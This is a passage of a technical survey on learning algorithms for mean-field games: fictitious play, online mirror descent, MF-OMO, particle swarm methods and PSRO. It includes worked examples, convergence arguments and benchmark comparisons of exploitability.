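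The Frank–Wolfe guarantee requires smooth rewards. In the beach-bar game of Perrin and colleagues, the penalty is the logarithm of the local crowd density, and the logarithm's slope grows without limit as the density approaches zero. The guarantee therefore does not cover this game unless one smooths the logarithm.

The same equivalence also applies to problems with a single agent. Suppose a robot must explore a building, visiting all places as evenly as possible. Its objective is the entropy of its visits, which is concave in the flow, and the gradient of the entropy gives a reward that is higher in rarely visited places. The robot's best policy is the equilibrium of a game in which players avoid crowds. Geist and colleagues show that an existing algorithm for this exploration problem is fictitious play.

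A potential also lets the algorithm choose a better weight. It can search the line between the average and the best response for the point where $F$ is highest, instead of fixing the weight in advance. In the two-road example, this moves the average from 1 to 0.6 in one step, although in games with more choices the line will rarely pass through the equilibrium.

In continuous-time games, the cost of moving usually rises smoothly with speed. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2022) shows that fictitious play in this setting is a variant of Frank–Wolfe. This variant linearizes the crowd part of the objective but keeps the rest exact, so it can exploit the smoothness of the movement cost and converge faster than plain Frank–Wolfe.

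Concavity matters for the rate, but some convergence results don't need it. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo work with a potential cost that players tend to lower. In round $k$, the potential falls by an amount proportional to $a_k/k$, apart from an error of order $1/k^2$, where $a_k$ measures how far the new response is from the average. The errors have a finite sum and the potential is bounded below, so the sum of $a_k/k$ is also finite. Since $a_k$ changes slowly, it must go to zero. Every limit point is therefore an equilibrium, even if the game has several. If the game is also monotone, the equilibrium is unique and the whole sequence converges to it.

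### Approximate best responses

When the game is too large for backward induction, or the model is unknown, each best response is only approximate. Elie, Pérolat and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games*, study how these errors accumulate. Their theorem covers monotone games in which players control their movement without noise and incur a smooth penalty for moving.

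Let $\ell_i$ be the payoff that the approximate best response in round $i$ gives up. If the population path it produces is also close to the path of the exact best response, the errors simply average out. After $n$ rounds they add

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i$$

to exploitability, plus a constant times the average distance between the two paths. An error of 0.01 in every round then adds only 0.01 through the payoff term.

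Without control over that distance, the payoff errors contribute

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (i+1)\,\ell_i,$$

which is about 0.5 after 100 rounds with an error of 0.01 each, and about 5 after 1,000. Errors in later rounds weigh more because the proof compares each new response with the previous one. If the previous one fell short by $\ell_i$, the new one can gain that much over it, and averaging does not shrink this gain. To converge under this bound, the errors must fall faster than $1/i$, and the approximate response must vary continuously with the average flow.

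Reinforcement learning usually falls under the weaker bound, because its guarantees concern the payoff, and a policy with nearly the best payoff can still send people to quite different places. Elie and colleagues estimate how many learning steps a fast version of Q-learning needs on a finite game. For the error to shrink like $n^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of steps in round $n$ must grow like $n^{2\alpha}$, so round 100 needs more than 10,000 times as many steps as round 1. Even then, the method may not satisfy the continuity condition.

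Exploitability is an average over players who start in different states. By another theorem in the same paper, if exploitability is at most $\epsilon^2$, then at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the population starts from states where nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$. An exploitability of 0.0001 thus means that at least 99% of players can gain at most 0.01 each, though the rest might gain more.

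*Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games* (2020) presents an algorithm for stationary games that updates the policy and the population distribution together, without solving a full decision problem in every round.

### Averaging movements instead of flows

In a recent variant, described in *Learning controls in mean field games* (Meynard, 2026), players average their controls, meaning the velocities they choose at each moment. If one best response goes left at a fork and another goes right, ordinary fictitious play sends half the population each way, while averaging the controls sends everyone down the middle.

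Meynard proves that fictitious play converges to the set of equilibria in potential games, even when they are not monotone. The cost may depend on other players' movements as well as their positions, and the two kinds of dependence need not be separable. The result also covers games with common noise, where convergence holds in a weaker sense. Meynard does not give a rate of convergence.

The convergence result assumes that, for any fixed crowd, a player's cost is convex in position and movement, so that a path halfway between two good paths is also good. An obstacle in the middle of the room violates this assumption, because the average of a path around its left side and a path around its right side goes through it. Meynard could relax the assumption only slightly and leaves open whether the averaging rule needs it.

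### Where fictitious play fails

Shapley's counterexample carries over to mean-field games. Half the population tries to match the other half's choice among three options, while the other half tries to be one option ahead, with the first option counting as one ahead of the third. Best responses cycle through the options, and the time spent on each option grows roughly in proportion to the time already elapsed. Each new response has less weight in the average, but the longer runs offset this, so the average keeps cycling too. The game is neither monotone nor a potential game.

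With the two messaging apps, fictitious play converges, but the equilibrium it reaches depends on the starting point. If 51% begin on app A, the best response is A in every round and the average share on A goes to 100%, whereas if 49% do, it goes to zero. When A's base reward is 1.2, any starting share on A below 40% leads everyone to B, the worse equilibrium. This happens because fictitious play acts here as a Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which increases the potential from its starting point without comparing distant local maxima.

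The average can converge without reaching an equilibrium. In the earlier game without an equilibrium, where road A's payoff drops from 1 to 0 once half the drivers use it, the average share on A converges to one half, but exploitability stays at about 0.25. A solver should therefore measure exploitability instead of only checking that the average has stopped changing.

When the population distribution affects how individuals move, as in an epidemic or on a congested road network, neither the $1/u$ proof nor the Frank–Wolfe argument applies. The algorithm still runs and may work, but the policy recovered from the average distribution no longer reproduces that distribution. Computing its exploitability therefore requires simulating the population again under that policy.

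## What does online mirror descent do differently?

Online mirror descent needs no best responses, whereas fictitious play has to find one in every round. Its latest policy also converges under suitable conditions, while that of fictitious play keeps jumping even when the average policy is close to equilibrium. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version for finite games in discrete time. Nemirovsky and Yudin developed mirror descent, the underlying optimisation method, around 1980.

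### The algorithm

The algorithm keeps a running total $Y_t(s,a)$ for every time step, state and action. All totals start at zero, which makes the first policy uniform. Round $k$ has four steps:

1. Compute the population path $\mu^k$ that arises when everyone uses the current policy $\pi^k$.
2. Work backwards to find the value of taking each action once and then returning to $\pi^k$:
$$Q^k_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a,\mu^k_t) + \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a,\mu^k_t)\sum_{a'} \pi^k_{t+1}(a' \mid s')\,Q^k_{t+1}(s',a').$$
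3. Add these values to the totals, multiplied by a step size $\eta$: $Y^{k+1} = Y^k + \eta\,Q^k$.
4. Set the next policy $\pi^{k+1}$ to the softmax of the totals $Y^{k+1}$ at temperature 1.

Computing a best response would replace the sum over $a'$ in step 2 with a maximum. In a small game with a known model, avoiding the maximum saves little computation, because both calculations take a single backward sweep. It saves more when a player has to estimate action values from simulated play, because evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one.

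Mirror descent also needs about half the memory of fictitious play. Fictitious play stores the latest best response, the average policy and a distribution for each, while mirror descent stores one table of totals and one distribution. In the largest test by Perolat and colleagues, mirror descent needed 5 terabytes instead of 10.

### Why the running total removes the bias

In the two-road example, only the difference between the totals for A and B matters. Each round adds $\eta(1.2 - 2p)$ to this difference, and the softmax turns it into the new share on A. With a step size of $\eta = 1$, the share on A goes 0.500, 0.550, 0.575, 0.587, 0.593 and converges to 0.6.

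Softmax at a fixed temperature of 1 stopped with a share of 0.533 of drivers on A. Under mirror descent, any difference in payoff keeps changing the gap between the two roads' totals, so the process can stop only where the payoffs are equal. By then the totals differ by about 0.405, which is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, so the softmax puts 60% of drivers on A even though the two roads are now equally good.

The total after $k$ rounds is $\eta k$ times the average of the action values so far. Playing the softmax of the total is therefore the same as playing the softmax of the average values at temperature $1/(\eta k)$. With a step size of 0.1, this temperature is 1 after ten rounds and 0.01 after 1,000. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff from defecting is always 1 higher than from cooperating, the share of cooperators with a step size of 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, and continues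 towards zero.

### How large a step is safe?

Near the equilibrium of the two-road example, each round multiplies a small error by $1 - 0.48\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The method is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a step size below about 4.2.

| Step size | Factor on a small error | Share on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | within 0.001 of 0.6 after about 90 rounds |
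| 1 | 0.52 | within 0.001 after 7 rounds |
| 2 | 0.04 | within 0.001 after 2 rounds |
| 4 | −0.92 | within 0.001 after about 55 rounds, overshooting each time |
| 5 | −1.4 | alternates between 0.31 and 0.89 |

With a step size of 5, the average share over time is still 0.6, so averaging the policies gives the equilibrium even though no single round comes close to it. The drivers earn only 0.43 on average, while a driver who always took the same road would earn 0.60. Perolat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which dynamics of this kind become chaotic even in simple games.

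The largest safe step depends on the scale of the payoffs. If the congestion terms on both roads were ten times as strong, the limit would fall from 4.2 to 0.4. A long horizon has a similar effect, because action values are sums of rewards over many time steps.

### Why it converges in monotone games

Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for a continuous-time version, in which the rounds are infinitely short. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall as the process runs. Let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium policy and $\mu^*$ its population path. With softmax policies, the Lyapunov function is

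$$H(\pi) = \sum_{t,s} \mu^*_t(s) \sum_a \pi^*_t(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*_t(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, between the equilibrium policy and the current one, with each state weighted by how often an equilibrium player visits it. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies agree in every state that an equilibrium player reaches.

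In continuous time, $\log \pi_t(a \mid s)$ grows at the rate $Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)$, where $V_t(s)$ is the average of the action values under the current policy. Actions that beat the average therefore gain probability. Putting this rate into $H$ gives

$$\frac{dH}{du} = -\sum_{t,s,a} \mu^*_t(s)\,\pi^*_t(a \mid s)\,\bigl(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\bigr) = -\bigl[J(\pi^*;\mu^\pi) - J(\pi;\mu^\pi)\bigr],$$

where $u$ is learning time. The second equality holds when the crowd does not affect movement. It means that $H$ falls at a rate equal to what a player would gain by switching from the current policy to the equilibrium policy while the crowd stays as it is.

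Monotonicity ensures that this gain is never negative:

$$J(\pi^*;\mu^\pi) - J(\pi;\mu^\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*;\mu^*) - J(\pi;\mu^*) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The first inequality is the monotonicity condition. The current policy does worst relative to $\pi^*$ when everyone else uses it too, because its choices are then crowded. The second inequality holds because $\pi^*$ is a best response to $\mu^*$. On the two roads, $H$ falls at rate $2(p-0.6)^2$, so it stops falling only at the equilibrium, $p=0.6$.

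The theorem requires the first inequality to be strict whenever two policies produce different population paths. Under that condition, the algorithm's policies converge to the set of equilibria, though Perolat and colleagues could not derive a convergence rate like the one they had for fictitious play.

### What discrete steps change

With whole rounds, $H$ also has a term that pushes it up:

$$H_{k+1} - H_k = -\eta\,\bigl[J(\pi^*;\mu^k) - J(\pi^k;\mu^k)\bigr] + D(\pi^k,\pi^{k+1}).$$

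Here $D(\pi^k,\pi^{k+1})$ is the divergence between the old policy and the new one, with the same weights as in $H$. It measures overshooting and grows roughly as $\eta^2$, while the gain grows as $\eta$. Near the two-road equilibrium, the gain is $2\eta(p-0.6)^2$ and the overshoot is $0.48\eta^2(p-0.6)^2$. The two terms are equal at $\eta = 2/0.48$, which is the limit of 4.2.

A small step size does not always make online mirror descent converge. In the population version of rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each option a third of the time and earns zero against any population. The current policy also earns zero against a population that uses it, so the gain term is zero. In continuous time, the population circles the equilibrium forever at a constant value of $H$. In discrete rounds, each update overshoots and no gain offsets it, so the population spirals outwards at any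 constant step size unless it starts exactly at the equilibrium. This game is weakly monotone but does not meet the strict condition in the theorem.

*Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves that the average regret of continuous-time mirror descent shrinks in proportion to $1/u$ in any mean-field game, monotone or not. Regret is how much more a player would have earned against the same crowds by using the best single policy in hindsight. The average regret of the circling rock–paper–scissors population goes to zero, because no fixed policy does better over a full cycle. But at any given moment a player could still gain by switching to the option that beats the most popular one.

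The steps can also shrink over time. Hadikhanloo, who first brought mirror descent to mean-field games, proved convergence with step sizes of $1/k$ in *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (2017). The result covers monotone continuous-time games with convex costs and no random noise in the players' movement. With shrinking steps, there is no need to know the stability limit, but convergence can be slow. In the two-road example, steps of $1/k$ take about 35 rounds to bring the share within 0.01 of 0.6, compared with four rounds at a constant step size of 1.

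### Convergence of the last policy

A method has last-iterate convergence when its latest policy approaches equilibrium, not only an average over rounds. Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024) explain in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* why this matters for deep learning. A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of several networks does not average their policies. A method with last-iterate convergence can output its latest policy without averaging.

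Isobe and colleagues study the proximal-point method, which underlies the prior descent that Cui and Koeppl had tested without a convergence proof. Each round solves a game that penalizes departing from the previous round's policy. In a one-shot game, this is mirror descent with the payoffs measured after the population has moved instead of before. In the two-road example, each round multiplies a small error by $1/(1+0.48\eta)$. This factor is between 0 and 1 for every step size $\eta$, so overshooting never causes instability.

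The policies produced by online mirror descent provably converge to the set of equilibria in weakly monotone games, including those with several equilibria. This result assumes that rewards change at a bounded rate as the crowd changes, that the crowd does not affect how players move, and that the first policy gives every action some probability. The key step in the proof is that each round brings the policy closer to every equilibrium policy by at least the divergence between the new and old policies.

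The paper's 2024 proof sketch then drops that divergence and relies instead on the claim that a policy far from equilibrium earns clearly less against the equilibrium crowd. This is false in the two-road example, where every policy earns 0.6 against a 60–40 split, so the argument for that example needs the divergence.

The penalised game in each round is itself hard to solve exactly. Isobe and colleagues approximate its solution with a modified mirror-descent update:

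$$\pi^{k+1}_t(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \sigma_t(a \mid s)^{\lambda\eta}\;\pi^k_t(a \mid s)^{1-\lambda\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q^k_t(s,a)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the reference policy, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and the action values include future penalties. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary mirror descent. A positive $\lambda$ makes old payoffs fade from the total, which stabilises the process but brings back the bias of a fixed temperature. For a small enough step, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - \lambda\eta/2$ per round. With $\lambda$ and $\eta$ both equal to 0.1, if the theorem permits that step, halving the divergence takes up to about 140 rounds.

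This exponential rate improves on the $1/k$ rate that *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (2024) proves for penalised games whose players may influence one another to different degrees. Neither result alone guarantees convergence to the original equilibrium, because the penalty shifts it. In the beach-bar game, exploitability kept falling when Isobe and colleagues regularly replaced the reference with the latest policy, while a fixed reference left a bias. They have not proved a convergence rate for the method with these replacements.

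The projection method of Aydın and colleagues has a proven last-iterate rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$ in the original game, but its rounds take a lot of computation because each projection requires solving a quadratic program. The bound on the computation per projection grows with the cube of $T|S||A|$. For ten states, five actions and five time steps, the cube is about 16 million, compared with about 2,500 operations for evaluating a policy.

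*Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial step to reduce overshooting. The algorithm takes the trial step, evaluates the costs there, and then updates from the original point using those costs. This approximates the proximal-point method without solving a game in each round. It updates the population flow directly and uses a separate variable, which plays the role of a value function, to penalise flows that no policy could produce.

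The resulting average flow can still slightly violate the rules of movement, so Bayraktar and colleagues extract the policy from the average and simulate the population again under that policy. In monotone continuous-time games with finitely many states and actions, the exploitability of the corrected average falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. This guarantee does not cover the last iterate.

### Which method wins on simulated crowds?

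Perolat and colleagues compared mirror descent with fictitious play on randomly generated games, a building evacuation, and populations that chase one another. Given a suitable step size, mirror descent converged faster in all of them. The building has 20 floors of 200 by 200 cells, and the game lasts 10,000 time steps. In a larger game, a crowd on a map of one million cells follows a point of interest that moves at random. This game has 273 billion states, because each cell is counted separately for every time step and every possible history of the moving point.

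The best step size varied by a factor of 10,000, from 0.1 in the random games to 0.0001 in the building and 0.00001 in a chase between four populations. In the building, each player receives a reward of 10 per time step on the ground floor, so action values can reach about 100,000, and even a small step changes the totals substantially.

Guo and Laurière ran a more recent comparison in their concert room. The crowd starts in 20 cells and makes 20 moves. A player's reward falls with distance from the two attractions and with the logarithm of the local density. In the noisy version, each move has a 50% chance of an extra random displacement. They also tested a 7-by-7 maze with one attraction, in which everyone starts in the same cell and makes ten moves. Every method started from uniformly random play and ran for 1,000 updates.

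| Game | Random movement | Method with lowest exploitability | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, weak congestion | no | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.0077 |
| Room, weak congestion | yes | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.00075 |
| Room, tenfold congestion | no | softmax fictitious play | 0.53 |
| Room, tenfold congestion | yes | fictitious play | 0.17 |
| Maze, weak congestion | no | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.045 |
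| Maze, weak congestion | yes | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.000095 |

With tenfold congestion, the step size of 0.1, which had worked best in the other tests, left exploitability high with or without random movement. A step size of 0.01 worked much better, with a final exploitability of 0.66 without random movement and 0.48 with it. Softmax fictitious play, which replaces the best response with a softmax at temperature 0.1, ended at 0.53 and 0.46. The results may be similar because 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.01 also bring the effective temperature of mirror descent to 0.1. If so, mirror descent's policy is still too smooth, and more updates should lower its exploitability.

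The logarithmic penalty helps explain why strong congestion is difficult. When a cell is almost empty, the penalty becomes a bonus that can reach about 58 per time step with weak congestion and 576 with congestion ten times stronger. One step towards the attractions adds at most 2.7 per time step. A large step size can therefore send much of the crowd to a cell that was empty in the previous round. Random movement probably helps by keeping fewer cells empty. Perolat and colleagues capped the logarithmic term in their building test to keep rewards bounded.

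The experiments also isolate the effect of the running total by comparing mirror descent with Boltzmann policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy in the same way but applies softmax only to the latest action values. Guo and Laurière multiplied those values by 0.1, the same coefficient as in mirror descent with a step size of 0.1. Without the running total, exploitability remained high in both the room and the maze, and the crowd in the noisy room stayed more spread out.

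Mirror descent is therefore the better choice for monotone games with moderate congestion, especially when movement is partly random. Fictitious play is safer when congestion is strong, or when nobody has tuned a step size, since its standard form doesn't need one. The evidence for fictitious play's advantage under strong congestion is limited, because Guo and Laurière tried only two step sizes for mirror descent. A value between 0.01 and 0.1, or one that shrinks over time, might have beaten fictitious play under tenfold congestion too. In practice, one can try several step sizes and keep the policy with the lowest exploitability.

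Checking exploitability does not help when a game has several equilibria. Mirror descent usually starts from uniform play. In the game with two equally good messaging apps, this is the unstable equilibrium where the population splits evenly. Both apps then accumulate payoff at the same rate, so the algorithm stays there with zero exploitability. If the starting policy gives app A 51%, the population ends up entirely on A.

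The convergence proof for mirror descent also stops applying when the crowd affects how players move. In an epidemic that Guo and Laurière simulated for 50 time steps, neither mirror descent nor fictitious play brought exploitability below 1% of its starting value within the computing time allowed, but a method that treats the equilibrium conditions as an optimisation problem did.

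## What works when the game has no helpful structure?

The convergence proofs for fictitious play and online mirror descent assume that the game is monotone or has a potential, and the proof for repeated best response assumes a contraction. Many games, including epidemic models and games in which people want to follow the crowd, have none of these properties. No polynomial-time method solves all such games unless every PPAD problem can be solved that fast. Methods that apply to any game therefore either have no guarantee of finding a Nash equilibrium or compute a weaker kind of equilibrium.

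### Equilibrium as a minimization problem

*MF-OMO* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2022), short for mean-field occupation measure optimization, turns the search for an equilibrium into a single minimization problem. The occupation measure $d_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the representative player is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$.

When the population flow $\nu$ is fixed, the player's expected reward is the sum of $d_t(s,a)\,r_t(s,a,\nu_t)$, which is linear in $d$. The constraints that the transition probabilities place on $d$ are also linear, so the player's problem is a linear program. Dividing $d_t(s,a)$ by its sum over actions gives the policy.

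Every linear program has a dual program, which here looks for a value $v_t(s)$ for each state and time step. These values define a slack for every action,

$$z_t(s,a) = v_t(s) - r_t(s,a,\nu_t) - \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a,\nu_t)\,v_{t+1}(s').$$

If every slack $z_t(s,a)$ is nonnegative, the values are upper bounds on what a player can earn, and the expected reward from $d$ is below the bound by exactly $\sum d_t(s,a)\,z_t(s,a)$. If that sum is zero, $d$ is optimal. At an equilibrium the player must also behave like the population, so $d$ must equal $\nu$.

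MF-OMO treats $\nu$, $v$ and $z$ as unknowns and minimizes the sum of three residuals:

- The flow residual adds up the squared violations of the rules of movement by $\nu$, including any mismatch with the starting distribution.
- The Bellman residual adds up the squared violations of the equation that defines the slacks.
- The complementarity residual is $\sum \nu_t(s,a)\,z_t(s,a)$, which is positive if people take actions that have positive slack.

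The slacks cannot be negative, and each $\nu_t$ must be a probability distribution. The minimum is zero whenever an equilibrium exists, and any $\nu$ that gives a value of zero is an equilibrium flow. Each term involves at most two consecutive time steps, so a computer can evaluate the terms in parallel, whereas backward induction must go through the steps in order.

On the two roads nobody moves between states, so the flow residual is zero and the objective is

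$$(v - (1.2-p) - z_A)^2 + (v - p - z_B)^2 + p\,z_A + (1-p)\,z_B.$$

At $p = 0.6$, the objective is zero when $v = 0.6$ and both slacks are zero. At $p = 0.5$, the lowest possible objective is 0.02, while exploitability is 0.1.

A small objective guarantees low exploitability, but the guarantee is weak. If the objective is at most $\delta^2$, exploitability is at most $C\delta + \delta^2$, where the constant $C$ depends on the game. $C$ is about 34,000 for a game with ten states, five actions, five time steps, transitions that do not depend on the mean field, and rewards between −1 and 1 that change no faster than the mean field. Guaranteeing an exploitability below 0.01 in that game would require an objective of about $10^{-13}$. If transitions depend on the mean field, $C$ can grow exponentially with the horizon. Extracting the policy and computing its exploitability is more practical.

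### Why the start matters

The objective is generally not convex because it contains products of unknowns. The complementarity residual multiplies $z$ by $\nu$, and if the crowd affects movement, the transition probabilities depend on $\nu$ and multiply both $\nu$ and $v$. No reformulation in the same variables could be convex in general, because the minimizers of a convex function form a convex set and a game can have several isolated equilibria.

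With the two messaging apps, choosing the best $v$ and $z$ for each share $p$ leaves a function of $p$ alone. It is zero at the three equilibria, 0, 1/2 and 1, and has peaks of height 0.1 at $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.8$. Going downhill from any share between the peaks leads to the unstable even split, which fictitious play would reach only by starting there. Minimizing the objective can therefore find equilibria that the learning methods miss, including unstable ones.

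Guo, Hu and Zhang prove convergence for projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. If the starting flow is close enough to an equilibrium flow and the step size is small enough, exploitability goes to zero. If that equilibrium is isolated, the method converges to it. The theorem requires smooth rewards and transition probabilities, but not monotonicity or a contraction. It does not give a convergence rate or specify how close the starting flow must be. From a distant start, the method can stop at a local minimum where the objective is positive, and the positive value shows that it has not found an equilibrium.

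If rewards are linear in the mean field and the crowd does not affect movement, a search can avoid this problem. At an equilibrium, either $\nu_t(s,a)$ or $z_t(s,a)$ is zero for every combination of time, state and action. The search tries each pattern of zeros, and fixing a pattern leaves a linear program. For the messaging apps, the pattern in which people use both apps gives $p = 1/2$, and the two patterns in which they use only one give $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, so the search finds all three equilibria. But there are $2^{T|S||A|}$ patterns, which is about $10^{75}$ for ten states, five actions and five time steps.

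### Tests on an epidemic and a herd

Guo and Laurière tested MF-OMO on the epidemic from the previous section. They minimized the objective with projected gradient descent and with Adam and NAdam, two common deep-learning optimizers that adapt the step size for each variable. They compared these with mirror descent, fictitious play and prior descent, starting every method from the same uniform policy and giving each a similar running time.

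Adam brought exploitability below 1% of its starting value in the fewest iterations and the least running time. With 50 time steps, no other method reached that threshold. With 100, projected gradient descent and NAdam also reached it, but the three learning methods did not. This is encouraging for games that the monotone theory doesn't cover, although the model has only two states, healthy and infected, and 1% of the starting exploitability is a modest target.

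Guo and Laurière's other test has several equilibria. A herd of animals chooses among five places for ten time steps, and an animal that stays in a place earns the maximum reward there when the whole herd is with it. That maximum is 1.5 in three of the places and a random number between 0 and 1 in the other two. Gathering in any one of the three best places is an equilibrium. Guo and Laurière drew 20 random starting points within a given distance of each of these equilibria and ran NAdam for 400 iterations.

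| Distance of start from target | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 45% | 25% |

The table gives the share of runs that ended closest to the intended equilibrium. At a distance of 1.0, the shares are close to the one in three expected from chance. Even at 0.05, about 30% of runs missed the target, so either this distance is outside the region that the theorem covers, or NAdam, which the theorem does not cover, left that region. Most of the runs that missed still found an equilibrium, and in every setting at least 19 in 20 runs brought exploitability below 0.1% of its starting value. Random restarts are therefore a reasonable way to find several equilibria but an unreliable way to reach a chosen one.

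Both experiments used MFGLib, an open-source Python library that contains mean-field games and solvers and lets users add their own.

### Minimizing exploitability directly

Since exploitability is zero exactly at an equilibrium, one could also minimize it directly. Guo, Hu and Zhang write that this is difficult because each evaluation requires computing a full best response and because exploitability is generally neither convex nor smooth. In the two-road example, its slope jumps from −0.8 to 1.2 at $p = 0.6$, so gradient descent with a fixed step size would keep overshooting the equilibrium.

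*Bench-MFG* (February 2026) avoids gradients by using particle swarm optimization, in a version called MF-PSO. Each particle is a candidate policy, stored as one number per state and action, which a softmax turns into probabilities. If $\theta_i$ is the position of particle $i$ and $u_i$ its velocity, each round computes

$$u_i \leftarrow w\,u_i + c_1\rho_1\,(b_i - \theta_i) + c_2\rho_2\,(b - \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + u_i.$$

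Here $b_i$ is the position with the lowest exploitability that the particle has found so far, and $b$ is the best that any particle has found. The weights $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Particles keep some of their momentum while being pulled towards good policies. The method needs no assumptions about the game, but it is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

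### Rankings on Bench-MFG

The benchmark covers stationary games with discounting, and it includes games from several classes:

- games without interaction, which are ordinary Markov decision processes
- games where the best response never changes
- monotone games, such as a beach bar that people want to be near but not crowded around
- potential games, such as a crowd spreading out through four rooms
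- cyclic games, such as rock–paper–scissors
- games where the crowd affects movement, such as an epidemic and a grid whose crowded cells are hard to enter

Another game has two beach bars and players who like crowds, so gathering at either bar is an equilibrium. Mirror descent and MF-PSO converged to gatherings at different bars, both with exploitability near zero.

The benchmark compares MF-PSO with seven other methods. Earlier sections covered five of them: the pure fixed-point algorithm, its damped version, fictitious play, Boltzmann policy iteration and mirror descent. The other two are policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy and then switches to the actions with the highest values, and a smoothed version that also averages the population over rounds.

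On the hand-built games, the ranking of the algorithms depends on the class of game. Mirror descent produced the best policy in the four rooms, Boltzmann policy iteration in the grid with blocked cells, and MF-PSO in the epidemic. Mirror descent often reached low exploitability, particularly in rock–paper–scissors, but it was very sensitive to its step size and temperature. Fictitious play converged even in some games that are not monotone.

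Hand-built games can favour particular methods, so the benchmark also generates random ones. The crowd's effects on movement and on rewards are each either added to a base value or multiplied by it. The table gives the average final exploitability over ten random games of each kind, with the effect on movement listed first.

| Method | 5 states (added, multiplied) | 5 states (multiplied, multiplied) | 25 states (added, added) | 25 states (multiplied, added) |
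|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Damped fixed point | 1.45 | 0.040 | 0.0009 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 | 0.041 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Smoothed policy iteration | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
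| MF-PSO | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

MF-PSO had the lowest exploitability on one kind of small game and the highest on both kinds of larger game. Results on the small games varied widely. In the first column, fictitious play averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 1.65, so a few hard games probably account for most of the difference between methods.

The plain fixed-point algorithm did surprisingly well with 25 states. A likely reason is that the crowd's effect in a large random game is a weighted average of many independent random numbers. Such an average changes little as the population shifts, so the best response rarely jumps. If this explanation is right, the larger random games are easier than their size suggests, and we can learn little from them about large games with strong congestion or herding.

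MF-PSO also scales poorly. With 400 states and six actions, each particle has 2,400 coordinates, and the benchmark used 200 particles. In one set of random games of this size, MF-PSO ended with an exploitability of about 5.3 after 432 seconds. The three best-response methods and two of the policy-iteration methods stayed below 0.001, and all of these except fictitious play took less than half as long as MF-PSO. In the four rooms, raising the number of particles from 50 to 800 on an ordinary processor lowered exploitability only from 0.985 to 0.642 and took ten times as long.

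For an unfamiliar game, it is therefore sensible to try the plain fixed-point algorithm first, as *Bench-MFG* recommends, and then fictitious play. MF-PSO is worth trying when there are only a few states, and MF-OMO when the crowd affects movement. *Bench-MFG* did not test MF-OMO, so there is no direct comparison of it with MF-PSO.

### Growing a small set of policies

Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, adapt a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) from games with few players. Mean-field PSRO starts with a single policy and repeats three steps:

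1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each player picks one policy from the current set and keeps to it.
2. Compute a best response, from among all policies, to the resulting population.
3. Add the best response to the set, or stop if the set already contains it.

In the two-road example, suppose the set contains only "always A". Everyone takes A, so the best response is "always B". Once that policy is added, the restricted game is the same as the full game and its equilibrium is the 60–40 split, so the algorithm stops.

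When the algorithm stops, no policy outside the set beats those inside it, so the population is at an equilibrium of the full game. It must stop eventually because there are finitely many deterministic policies. With ten states, five actions and five time steps there are about $10^{35}$ of them, so the hope is that the algorithm needs only a few.

The difficult step is solving the restricted game. In a game with few players, the payoff of any mixture of policies is a weighted average of the entries in a table that lists the payoffs for each combination of policies. In a mean-field game, rewards can depend nonlinearly on the population, so such a table is not enough. Muller and colleagues search for the restricted equilibrium with an evolutionary algorithm, which has no general guarantee of finding one.

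### Equilibria with a mediator

This difficulty led researchers to weaker equilibria, which simple learning rules find in every game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly chooses a plan for the whole population and privately recommends a policy to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by committing to their own policy before hearing the recommendation.

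Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator always chooses the same plan. The mediator can also solve coordination problems. For the two messaging apps, it could toss a coin and recommend the same app to everyone. Each person would then get 2, compared with 1.5 at the even split, and nobody would gain by ignoring the recommendation.

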